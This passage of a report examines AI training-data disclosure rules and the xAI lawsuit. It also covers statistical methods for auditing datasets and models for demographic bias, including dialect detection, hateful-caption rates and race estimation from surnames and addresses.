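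The seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which OpenAI dated September 2, contains much more than its California filing. The table compares it with the requirements of both laws:

| Information | California law | EU form | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners | Large public datasets and main crawled sites | Common Crawl, with other sources described by type |
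| Amount of text | Number of data points, or a range | One of three ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Share from each source | Not required | Not required | Not given |
| Languages | Not a listed topic | General description | "Multilingual, with strong English coverage" |
| Filtering | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data | Removal of illegal content, plus an optional field | Filters for quality, safety and other purposes, without figures |
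| Demographic groups | Not a listed topic | No separate field | Not given |

The form also has a field for "other relevant characteristics" of the data, where a developer could report on demographic groups. OpenAI used it to state an intention, writing that the corpus "aims to provide broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage". A company that wanted to build a hiring tool on GPT-6 Astra could not learn from the summary how much of the English text came from India or Nigeria, or how much was in African American English.

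OpenAI also names none of the websites it crawled, listing only types of site, such as patent repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals". According to a footnote in the Commission's notice, developers must list the domain names that make up the top 10% by amount of content. Elsewhere, the Commission describes this item as a summary in narrative form, so it is arguable whether OpenAI's answer is sufficient. A list of sites would help researchers look for regional and linguistic gaps, even without demographic figures.

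### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over its training data law, AB 2013, on December 29, 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argues that the law is too vague and violates its free speech rights by forcing it to describe how it builds its Grok models.

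On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win (Insurance Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit heard arguments in the appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so neither court has settled whether it is constitutional. Developers must comply in the meantime.

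### The case for disclosure and the case against

California argues that the summaries help people compare AI systems and judge where biases might come from. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization that supports the state, argues in its account of *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large companies control what the public knows about systems that affect the information people see. The strength of these arguments depends on how much the summaries contain, because a reader can't compare the biases of two systems whose developers both report using "publicly available data".

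In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only a high-level description, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Vague filings make both positions easier to maintain. A list of every site and its share of the corpus would be far more useful to both auditors and competitors. At the November hearing, a judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

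Copyright lawsuits have also encouraged developers to disclose little, as Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case over books. In BookCorpus, Bandy and Vincent found 788 copies of a sentence telling readers who had not bought the book to return to Smashwords and purchase a copy. A developer who discloses using such a dataset makes it easier for the books' authors to sue.

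Demographic summaries would carry less of both risks, because the share of pages in a dialect doesn't identify a website or an author. But developers would usually have to estimate the figures, because they rarely have group labels. IBM's score of 95 suggests that some companies can publish far more than they do now. However, IBM sells mainly to businesses and may not face the same pressures as a company with a popular chatbot.

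### Contents and reasons for selection

Orr doubts that longer lists would solve the problem. A list shows what a dataset includes but not why its makers chose it, so the people affected can't dispute the choice. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI must decide which pages their web crawlers visit first, but they don't disclose how. Orr adds that developers make many of these decisions as they go along, and that documentation written afterward makes the decisions look more orderly than they were.

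The GPT-6 Astra summary supports this criticism. OpenAI names its crawler and says it is designed to obey robots.txt files, but does not explain how it ranks pages. Common Crawl has explained its ranking rule, so Baack could identify whom the rule might disadvantage and Ostendorff could simulate its effects.

Documenting the reasons for decisions about a dataset is not enough either, because researchers need the data itself to measure bias. DataComp filtered with CLIP for a sensible reason unrelated to sex, and Hong and colleagues had to compare the images before and after filtering to find out how it changed women's share. Similarly, Girrbach and colleagues could count which groups appear with crime-related captions because they could download the images and captions of LAION-400M.

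California's law requires developers to state the purpose of any cleaning or processing of their data. OpenAI's stated purpose is "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models". Someone whose pages OpenAI had filtered out could not tell from this which rule removed them, or whether that rule removed other people's pages less often.

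## How auditors search an unlabeled corpus for bias

The summaries AI companies publish contain almost no demographic figures, so anyone who wants to know how a corpus depicts a group has to examine the data. This is called a corpus audit. The records have no group labels, so the auditor must first identify which ones concern a woman, a Muslim or a speaker of a particular dialect. Mistakes at that stage affect every later figure.

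### The procedure

Audits of text and audits of images follow much the same steps:

1. Draw a sample, because the full corpus is usually too large to process.
2. Find the records that concern people, by looking for words such as "Muslim", for features of a dialect, or for faces and bodies in images.
3. Use software to assign each of these records to a group.
4. Measure each group's share of the records, and what appears alongside it, such as crime words or insults.
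5. Have people label some of the same records, and compare their answers with the software's.

Sampling introduces little error. If 1% of a corpus mentions a group, a random sample of a million pages will put the share between about 0.98% and 1.02%. Errors by the software in steps 2 and 3 can be far larger, and a bigger sample does not reduce them. Only the last step can reveal these errors, but it is also the most expensive, and the audits below differ considerably in how much of it they include.

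### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

The simplest way to find mentions of groups of people is to search for a list of words. This is fast, and anyone can check the list to see what it will match. But many words for groups have other meanings. A search for "blind" finds blind dates as well as blind people, and a search for "Asian" finds recipes. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a second step to address this. After a search for 97 keywords finds a sentence, a small classifier uses the sentence and a short definition, such as "a person of asian race/ethnicity", to predict whether the keyword has that meaning.

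Word lists also can't distinguish an insult from a complaint about one. A sentence objecting that people take every Black person for a criminal contains the same words as a racist sentence. Auditors therefore use models that process the whole text, either small fine-tuned models or prompted large language models.

Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, compared the two kinds of model. They combined twelve existing datasets into 46,781 English texts, including stereotypes, hate speech and sentences that link occupations to a gender. The task was to detect whether a text was biased and which of nine characteristics it targeted, such as race, religion or disability. The table shows four of the models. For the prompted ones, each text came with ten relevant examples.

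| Detector | F1 score | Unbiased texts wrongly flagged | Biased texts missed | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, prompted | 75.2 | 18.6% | 35.9% | 371 ms |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 88.8 | 55.7% | 4.6% | 591 ms |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 93.0 | 32.5% | 3.3% | 36 ms |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 93.8 | 22.5% | 4.7% | 102 ms |

The small fine-tuned models were more accurate and faster, which matters to an auditor with a billion pages to check. However, they were trained on other texts from the same twelve datasets, and a real crawl contains many kinds of writing that these datasets don't cover. Their accuracy also varied by dataset. DeBERTa had a perfect F1 score on two of them but only 77.2 on StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes.

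Llama Guard 3, a model built to moderate chatbots, scored 90.1 on a hate-speech dataset and 0 on a dataset about gender and occupations. A developer who screened a corpus with it might remove most of the slurs but keep nearly all the sentences that assume nurses are women.

All the detectors had trouble with texts that target people for two characteristics at once, which made up about 12% of the biased texts. DeBERTa's miss rate differed by up to 31 percentage points between texts that target both gender and race and texts that target only one of them. For gender and sexual orientation, the gap was 28 points. The corresponding gaps were 37 and 44 points for RoBERTa-large, but only 9 and 16 points for Llama 3.1 70B, which raised many false alarms. An audit that relied on one of the fine-tuned models could therefore undercount abuse aimed at Black women, for example, while counting other racist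 abuse fairly well.

### Why rare groups are hard to count

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the documents it flags if its target is rare. Suppose 0.1% of a million documents are in a certain dialect, and a detector flags 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.5% of the others (its specificity). It would flag 900 documents in the dialect and 4,995 that are not, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong.

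| | In the dialect | Not in the dialect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |

Only 900 of the 5,895 flagged documents, about 15%, are in the dialect. An auditor who reported the flagged share as the dialect's share would put it at 0.59% of the corpus, nearly six times the true figure. Any other measurement of the flagged documents, such as how many contain insults, would mostly describe text in other kinds of English.

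If the auditor knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity, the true share is

(flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the formula gives (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.001, which is the correct share. But the auditor needs to know the specificity very precisely. If the auditor believed it was 99.4% instead of 99.5%, the estimated share would be negative.

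It is safer to have people read some of the flagged documents. If they read 400 at random and find that 61 are in the dialect, the auditor can estimate that about 15% of all 5,895, or about 899, are in the dialect. Allowing for chance, the range is roughly 690 to 1,110.

The detector also missed 100 documents, which are harder to find because they are scattered among the 994,105 it did not flag. An auditor who read 1,000 unflagged documents at random would probably find none of the missed ones, a result that would be compatible with anything from zero to nearly 3,000 missed documents. If the detector gives scores, the auditor can read many documents that scored just below the cutoff and a few that scored far below it, then weight each set by the number of documents it represents.

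The same arithmetic applies to the benchmark of bias detectors, where about 70% of the texts were biased. If only 1% of the pages in a crawl were biased, DeBERTa's error rates would produce 9,530 correct detections and 222,750 false alarms per million pages, so only about 4% of the flagged pages would be biased. This estimate is probably too low, because many of the unbiased texts in the benchmark mention a group and are easy to mistake for biased ones, while most web pages, such as dishwasher instructions, are not. Still, an F1 score of 93.8 on the benchmark is a poor guide to how reliable the flags would be in a crawl.

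### African American Language in twelve corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) carried out one of the more thorough audits of a single dialect, which they call African American Language. They point out that not all African Americans use it and that some other people do. They searched twelve mostly English corpora with the dialect model that Dodge and colleagues had used on C4. For the largest corpora, they used samples of 250 gigabytes.

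The model rated very few documents as closest to the dialect:

| Corpus | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The researchers included FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages, as a baseline for strict filtering. RedPajama-v2 has the highest share and is relatively lightly filtered. The RedPajama figure omits the copyrighted parts of that corpus, which are no longer available.

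The audit is unusual for its human check. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics read texts that the model had picked out of C4. Between them they made 1,054 judgments about whether a text contained recognizable features of the dialect. A higher score from the model should have meant a better chance of finding such features, but the opposite happened:

| Score from the dialect model | Documents in C4 | Texts with features of the dialect |
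|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or above | 120 | 23.0% |

Many of the wrongly chosen documents were lists of search terms or musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne. The detector had learned from tweets, where such names may be a good clue to how a person writes. In a web crawl, they turn up on pages with hardly any sentences. Raising the cutoff, the usual way to make a detector more reliable, would have made this one worse.

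Multiplying the number of documents in each row by the share that the annotators confirmed gives a corrected count of about 25,300 out of 60,200, or 42%. But the model had marked 280,604 documents in C4 as closest to the dialect, and the published check does not cover the rest. Those documents presumably scored below 0.5, which can still be the highest score because the model chooses among four categories. The annotators also did not look for documents that the model had missed.

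The conclusion that the dialect is scarce holds despite these problems. Even if the model had detected only one in ten of the relevant documents, with no false positives, the dialect would make up less than 1% of C4. The exact percentages and small differences between corpora are much less certain.

Deas and colleagues also examined how well the texts represent speakers of the dialect. Annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they saw features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a person. Others came from companies' social media accounts that imitated the dialect to sell something. At least 12% of the documents that the model selected from C4 shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are a real use of the dialect, but a model trained mainly on them would poorly represent how people talk to a doctor or write to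 a landlord.

The annotators rated 24.5% of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9% as inappropriate for a language model to produce. These figures are much less reliable than the others, and three other speakers might have given quite different percentages. The annotators agreed well on whether a text contained the dialect (kappa of 0.747), but kappa was only 0.188 for appropriateness and −0.021 for stereotypes, which is no better than chance.

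Finally, Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on texts from RedPajama-v2. They compared texts that the dialect model had scored at 0.8 or above with an equal number that it had scored as highly for White-aligned English. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove texts from the first set. Two of the other three had been trained with Wikipedia among their examples of good writing.

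This may not show that filters penalize the dialect, because in C4, fewer than a third of the texts with such scores contained it. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the filters may have rejected many pages because they were lists of rappers, which would be reasonable. The texts in the first set were also shorter on average, and some filters favor longer texts.

Deas and colleagues ran a second test on texts whose origin they knew. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations than tweets or lyrics, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. Few people post transcripts of their conversations online, so they suggest that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share more than the filters do. The second test had no comparison texts in standard English, so it can't show how much the dialect itself lowers a score.

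### Finding and removing negative associations

Udagawa and colleagues at IBM studied how web pages describe groups of people as well as how often they mention them. They sampled more than 3 million English documents from Common Crawl and used a keyword list and a word-meaning classifier to find the sentences about people. A second classifier then rated each sentence's "regard" for the group as positive, neutral or negative.

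Both classifiers learned from labels supplied by Mixtral, a larger language model. The average kappa between the word-meaning classifier and Mixtral was 0.59. For a few groups, people also labeled the sentences, and they agreed with each other and with the models about equally well (0.56 to 0.70). The regard classifier had an F1 score of 0.91, but two versions of Mixtral had checked the test answers. The score therefore shows that the small classifier imitates Mixtral well, but it doesn't show that people would agree with the classifier.

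For a word w and a group a, the researchers first calculated how often w appears in sentences about a, divided by its average frequency across comparable groups. This ratio is close to the one inside PMI. It is not very informative on its own, since the top words for "arab" were mostly other group names like "palestinian" and "syrian". The second ratio is the share of sentences with both w and a that are rated negative, divided by one third, the average share across the three ratings. The final score is the smaller of the two ratios, so a word scores highly only if it is both unusually common with the group and unusually negative. For example, if a word appears four times as often as average with a group, and 60% of those sentences are negative, the ratios are 4 and 1.8 and the score is 1.8.

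"Terrorist" ranked near the top for "arab", and "supremacist" for "white". White people had the highest share of negative sentences of any racial group, at over 20%. This may partly reflect when writers mention race. A news report might describe attackers as white in a racist attack but not in an ordinary robbery.

To reduce such associations, the team deleted negative sentences until they made up no more than 1% of the sentences about each group. "Supremacist" then appeared with "white" 19% as often as before, and "racists" 18% as often. "Terrorist" appeared with "arab" 46% as often, while "generosity" and "hospitality" became up to 12% more common.

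These reductions are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers had chosen words that occur mainly in negative sentences, so deleting negative sentences was almost certain to make them rarer. They did not train a language model on the balanced text, because of the cost, so nobody knows whether it would have been less biased. The method can also remove useful information. One sentence they give as a candidate for deletion reports that three white men assaulted someone while making racist comments. A model trained without such reports would learn less about racist violence.

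Auditors can add text as well as delete it. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a pipeline that removes explicit stereotypes, then adds altered copies of existing sentences to make up for missing groups. The simplest example is changing "he" to "she" throughout a sentence about an engineer.

### Hateful captions at two dataset sizes

Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu have audited the LAION datasets several times to test some developers' argument that a large enough dataset doesn't need careful selection because good examples will outweigh bad ones. The first audit, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), found that LAION-400M contained pornography, images of rape, racist slurs and demeaning stereotypes. It did not show whether a larger dataset would have more or less of this material.

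Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared LAION-400M with the roughly 2 billion English image-caption pairs in a later version. They took 100,000 captions from each of the two datasets' 160 files, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the later version. They used an existing classifier to score each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen cutoff.

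The rate was higher in the larger dataset at every cutoff and for all three kinds of speech. For hateful speech it reached about 0.7%, compared with 0.6% in the smaller one. The researchers report that the rate of captions scoring above 0.5 on any of the three scales was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. An earlier version of the audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), allowed for sampling error by comparing the lowest plausible rate in the larger dataset with the highest plausible rate in the smaller one, and still reported an increase of 12.26%.

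Hateful captions are rare, so many of the flagged ones could be false alarms. The classifier gave a hate score of 0.90 to a caption claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call political opinion. False alarms distort a comparison between datasets less than a count of hateful captions. If the classifier wrongly flags the same share of harmless captions in both datasets, the difference between the two rates comes from hateful captions. The true relative increase would then be larger than 12%, because false alarms add the same amount to both rates. This reasoning fails if the classifier wrongly flags a larger share of the harmless new captions.

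The audit does not prove that size caused the increase, because LAION's developers had also relaxed the CLIP filter by lowering its threshold from 0.30 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation. Another is that the developers had to draw on worse parts of Common Crawl to find enough pairs. To separate the two, someone would have to apply the 0.30 threshold to the larger dataset and measure again.

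Removing sexual or violent images would not remove every hateful caption either, because an ordinary photograph can have a hateful caption. Some of these captions remained when the researchers filtered the image-caption pairs by a score for unsafe images.

Later tests on models had mixed results. Girrbach and colleagues cite a comparison in which training on the larger dataset instead of the smaller one doubled a model's gender skew. They also cite results in which the same change made some smaller models less likely to classify people in harmful ways.

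### Two tools in the news in 2026

In the summer of 2026, news outlets described two tools as ways to find bias in training data. Neither tool's paper reports what share of the biased records in a real training set the tool finds, which is the figure a buyer would most want.

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (ICT Health, *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, 2026). It looks for shortcuts, which are features that help a model guess the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. For example, if a cancer clinic often photographs moles beside a ruler and a general clinic doesn't, a model can learn to associate rulers with cancer (The Jerusalem Post, *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*).

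G-AUDIT gives every recorded attribute, such as a patient's sex or the year of the image, two scores. "Utility" measures how much the attribute reveals about the target label. It is based on mutual information,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is what remains of it once the attribute A is known. "Detectability" measures how well a model can work out the attribute from the image or text alone. A shortcut needs both, because a model can't exploit something that it can't see. These are some of the scores for 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label:

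| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's dimensions are probably clues to the camera or clinic. To judge how much harm a utility of 0.05 could do, the researchers gave the images an artificial mark that was equally informative about the diagnosis. They trained a model on the marked images, then tested it on images where the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis. Its AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since real clinics are unlikely to reverse a pattern completely.

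To check G-AUDIT's detectability scores, Drenkow and colleagues compared them with an established method that looks for the attributes inside a trained model. On 34,386 intensive-care records, the two methods ranked attributes similarly, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.92 depending on the type of model. This supports the scores, but the comparison did not test whether G-AUDIT finds known biases and ignores harmless patterns. The researchers say a medical expert still has to decide which patterns are harmful.

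The tool can't be used on an unlabeled corpus because it needs both target labels and recorded attributes. A low score for skin color means only that skin color does little to predict the label in that dataset. The dataset could still be unfair to people with dark skin, for example if it had hardly any pictures of dark skin. In doctors' notes, the medical specialty predicted some kinds of stigmatizing language better than the patient's race or sex did. But all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently.

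The second tool is UnBias-Plus, from the Vector Institute in Toronto. *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that marks biased phrases in a text, explains each choice and suggests neutral wording. This is more like an editor's assistant than the screen for training data described in Digital Journal's *A new Vector tool screens AI training data for bias* (2026).

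A test of UnBias-Plus used 350 samples, half of them biased, from a collection of news text that experts had annotated for media bias. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged most of the results. The larger version of UnBias-Plus removed 60.6% of the bias in the biased samples and marked 71% of the biased words. The smaller version removed 57.5% of the bias but marked 85% of the words. The larger version was better at leaving unbiased text alone, scoring 4.16 out of 5 compared with the smaller version's 3.44. Between 3.6% and 5.3% of the phrases in their output were fabricated.

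Radwan and colleagues did not run the tool on a training corpus, and they recommend it as an aid for human reviewers, not a final authority. It might well help an editor check a single article. Its mistakes on unbiased text would matter much more in a corpus where biased passages are rare, and 175 unbiased samples are too few to measure the rate of those mistakes precisely.

### Should software assign race and gender?

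Most of these audits depend on software to decide which group a person or text belongs to, so they are open to the objection that they repeat the assumptions they are meant to examine. A classifier that has only the labels "male" and "female" cannot correctly label anyone else. One that infers race from a face treats race as visible and fixed, and it may have been trained on the same stereotyped pictures that the auditor wants to measure.

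Text audits have a similar difficulty. When Majumdar and colleagues combined their datasets, one treated prejudice against Arabs as racial and another treated it as religious. The researchers counted it as racial and counted antisemitism as both racial and religious. Both choices are defensible, but others would have changed the error rates for race and religion. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral's judgments, which both of their classifiers copied, may be biased.

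Auditors' basic defense of estimating who appears in the data is that, without some estimate, nobody could have shown that a filter removed more women than men. Hong's and Girrbach's teams also presented their labels as software estimates, and Girrbach's team checked them against human judgment. Deas and colleagues classified the language of a text, not the race of its author, and asked speakers of the dialect to check the results.

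How much the objection matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. Images show a model only people's appearance, so labels based on appearance are suitable for studying what the model could learn about people who look a certain way. These labels are much less suitable for checking whether a dataset includes enough transgender people or Latinos, because that depends on how people identify.

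Detector errors are harder to correct when the labels are used to delete pages than when they are used to count them. Majumdar and colleagues warn that detectors can mistake people's legitimate writing about their own identity for bias, and so silence the groups they are supposed to protect. An auditor can correct a count by having people check a sample of pages, but if a developer has automatically deleted every flagged page, the sample would show how many harmless pages were lost without identifying which ones.

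## How to audit a model when group labels are missing

To check whether a lender's model approves one group less often than another, an auditor needs to know who belongs to which group. Lenders, insurers and tax agencies often have only names, addresses and financial records. An auditor can estimate the missing labels from these records, calculate without labels how large the gap could be, or collect true labels for a small sample.

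### Why institutions lack the labels

US rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally bar lenders from recording the race or ethnicity of applicants for credit cards, car loans and student loans. Mortgages are an exception because a separate law requires lenders to record and report this information. Lenders may also invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, if they use the answers only to check their own compliance. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, point out that the lack of data hinders both regulators and lenders' own compliance staff.

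Health plans lack race data for most of their members, partly because collecting it is expensive and people fear discrimination if they answer. The US tax agency does not ask taxpayers their race. When Meta settled a housing discrimination lawsuit in 2022, it agreed to measure racial differences in who sees its advertisements. It had to estimate users' race to do so, and later worked with the polling company YouGov to ask some users directly.

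The European Union restricts the use of data such as ethnic origin or religion, but Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes a narrow exception for developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. They may use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterward. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those rules and extending the exception to other AI systems. The exception doesn't require people to disclose their ethnicity or religion, so a developer may still have few labels.

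### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The best-known substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study unequal care. It combines two facts from the US census: how people with a given surname describe their race, and where each racial group lives. For surname s, area g and group r, the estimated probability is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′),

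where the sum runs over all groups r′. P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area, which is different from the group's share of the area's residents.

In an invented country of 200 million White people and 40 million Black people, 40% of people named Carter are Black. An applicant named Carter lives in an area with 2,000 White and 1,600 Black residents.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
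| Share of people named Carter | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of the group living in the area | 0.00001 | 0.00004 |
| Product | 0.000006 | 0.000016 |
| Estimated probability | 27% | 73% |

The applicant is probably Black, even though most Carters and most people in the area are White. Black people make up a much larger share of Carters and of the area's residents than of the country as a whole (17%), so the two clues reinforce each other.

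Multiplying the probabilities based on surname and address is valid only if surname and address are unrelated within each group. This assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live near one another. A later version, BIFSG, adds first names and needs a similar assumption about them.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement. Republican staff of a congressional committee called BISG "junk science". In 2023 Colorado drafted a rule that would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG and test for differences in outcomes. New York's 2024 guidance lets insurers infer group membership with accepted statistical methods but does not prescribe one.

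### Likeliest group or weighted average

BISG produces probabilities, and an auditor has to turn them into approval rates for each group. One way is to assign each person to their most likely group, often leaving out anyone whose top probability is below a threshold such as 0.8. The other is to split each person between the groups by probability. An applicant who is 73% likely to be Black and 27% likely to be White counts as 0.73 of a person in the Black approval rate and 0.27 in the White one.

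Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* when each method gives wrong results. In their examples, 100 people live in a rich area and 100 in a poor one. The rich area has 70 Blue and 30 Green residents, the poor area has 30 Blue and 70 Green, and the auditor knows only where each applicant lives. The first two rows below use their figures, and the third reverses the second so that lenders favor Blue applicants over their Green neighbors. Gaps are Blue minus Green approval rates, in percentage points.

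| Treatment of neighbors | Rich area, Blue / Green approved | Poor area, Blue / Green approved | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Green favored | 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Blue favored | 80% / 70% | 30% / 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

Assigning each person to the most likely group treats everyone in the rich area as Blue and everyone in the poor area as Green. It therefore measures the gap between the areas, which is larger than the gap between the groups in all three cases.

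Weighting gives the right answer when lenders treat neighbors alike. In general, the weighted approval rate for group u differs from the true rate by

−E[Cov(1(A = u), Y | Z)] / P(A = u),

where A is the true group, Y is 1 for an approval, and Z is the information used to guess the group, here the area. The covariance is positive if members of group u get more approvals than their neighbors, and the estimate is then too low. Weighting therefore understates the gap when lenders favor Blue applicants over Green ones in the same area, which is the kind of discrimination an auditor would most want to find.

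Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record race. The public files contain no surnames, so the researchers estimated race from the census tract alone. Assigning each applicant to the most likely group overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. This was partly because Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in tracts populated mainly by their own group than elsewhere.

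Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. But Chen and colleagues don't recommend a low threshold, because its smaller error came from two opposite errors partly canceling out, and this might not happen in other data.

### Why a gap can often only be bounded

Both methods give a single estimate of the gap in approval rates, although the data usually fit many different gaps. Suppose 100 applicants share a surname and an area. According to census data, 60 are Blue and 40 are Green, and the bank approved 50 of them. If all 50 approvals went to Blue applicants, the approval rates are 83% for Blue applicants and 0% for Green ones. If 40 went to Green applicants and 10 to Blue ones, the rates are 17% for Blue and 100% for Green. The gap could be anywhere from 83 points in favor of Blue applicants to 83 points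 in favor of Green ones, and more data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

In general, if n people share the same clues, g of them are Green and y have approvals, the number of approved Green applicants x must satisfy

max(0, g + y − n) ≤ x ≤ min(g, y).

Kallus and colleagues apply this rule to every combination of surname and area, then add up the results to find the smallest and largest possible gaps. They prove that these limits are the tightest possible with two groups and no further assumptions.

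Better clues narrow the range. Suppose one area has 95 Blue and 5 Green applicants and 80 approvals, and another has 5 Blue and 95 Green applicants and 40 approvals. Between 0 and 5 Green applicants were approved in the first area, and between 35 and 40 in the second. The Green approval rate is therefore between 35% and 45%, and the Blue rate between 75% and 85%. The smallest possible gap is 75 − 45 = 30 points and the largest is 85 − 35 = 50, so the auditor can be sure Blue applicants have an advantage. Weighting would estimate the gap at 36 points.

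Kallus and colleagues tested this on 14,903 mortgage applications from White, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants. They tried to infer race from the applicant's county, income or both. Every range contained the true gap, but the ranges were wide and all included zero. Adding income to county barely helped. The data also lacked surnames, so BISG, which uses them, might have given narrower ranges. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted patients' race very well and the ranges were narrow.

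An auditor can also combine datasets that each lack some of the information needed. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model decides on loans from savings and occupation. The bank's records include both but not ethnicity, while census tables show the ethnicity of people in each occupation. Neither source shows how much the members of each ethnic group in an occupation have saved. The method generates many combined datasets that fit both sources, runs the bank's model on each one, and reports the range of gaps between ethnic groups.

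In 25,000 simulated cases, this range always contained the true gap. The average of the possible gaps is a less dependable estimate. Its errors nearly cancelled out across all cases, averaging 0.002, but their standard deviation was 0.151, or 15 percentage points. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and computation grows exponentially as variables are added. The census population must also resemble the bank's applicants.

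### Proxy errors in North Carolina insurance data

Lenders' audits usually use regression to estimate the gap between groups. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) examines what happens when estimated race replaces true race in such a regression. It uses voter records from North Carolina, where voters report their race when they register.

The data cover 1,851,858 voters with driver's licenses in 100 ZIP codes. The researchers gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They then estimated race with BIFSG and assigned each voter to the most likely racial group.

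The table of results lists an "accuracy" of 73.9% for Black voters, which is easy to misread. It means that 280,480 of the 379,681 voters whom the method labeled Black were Black. But the data contain 433,825 Black voters, so the method identified only about 65% of them. It labeled 140,072 Black voters White and 82,036 White voters Black.

Such errors mix the groups' premiums together. If n(k→j) is the number of people from group k who receive label j, and β(k) is the true difference between group k's average premium and that of White voters, then the average difference for everyone with label j is

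Σ n(k→j) β(k) / Σ n(k→j).

Black voters' average premium was $2.655 a month higher than White voters' when race was self-reported. BIFSG labeled many White voters as Black, which lowers the expected average of the group labeled Black to $2.084 above the true White average. It also labeled many Black voters as White, which raises the expected average of the group labeled White to $0.372 above the true White average. These labeling errors alone should therefore reduce the measured gap to $2.084 − $0.372 = $1.712.

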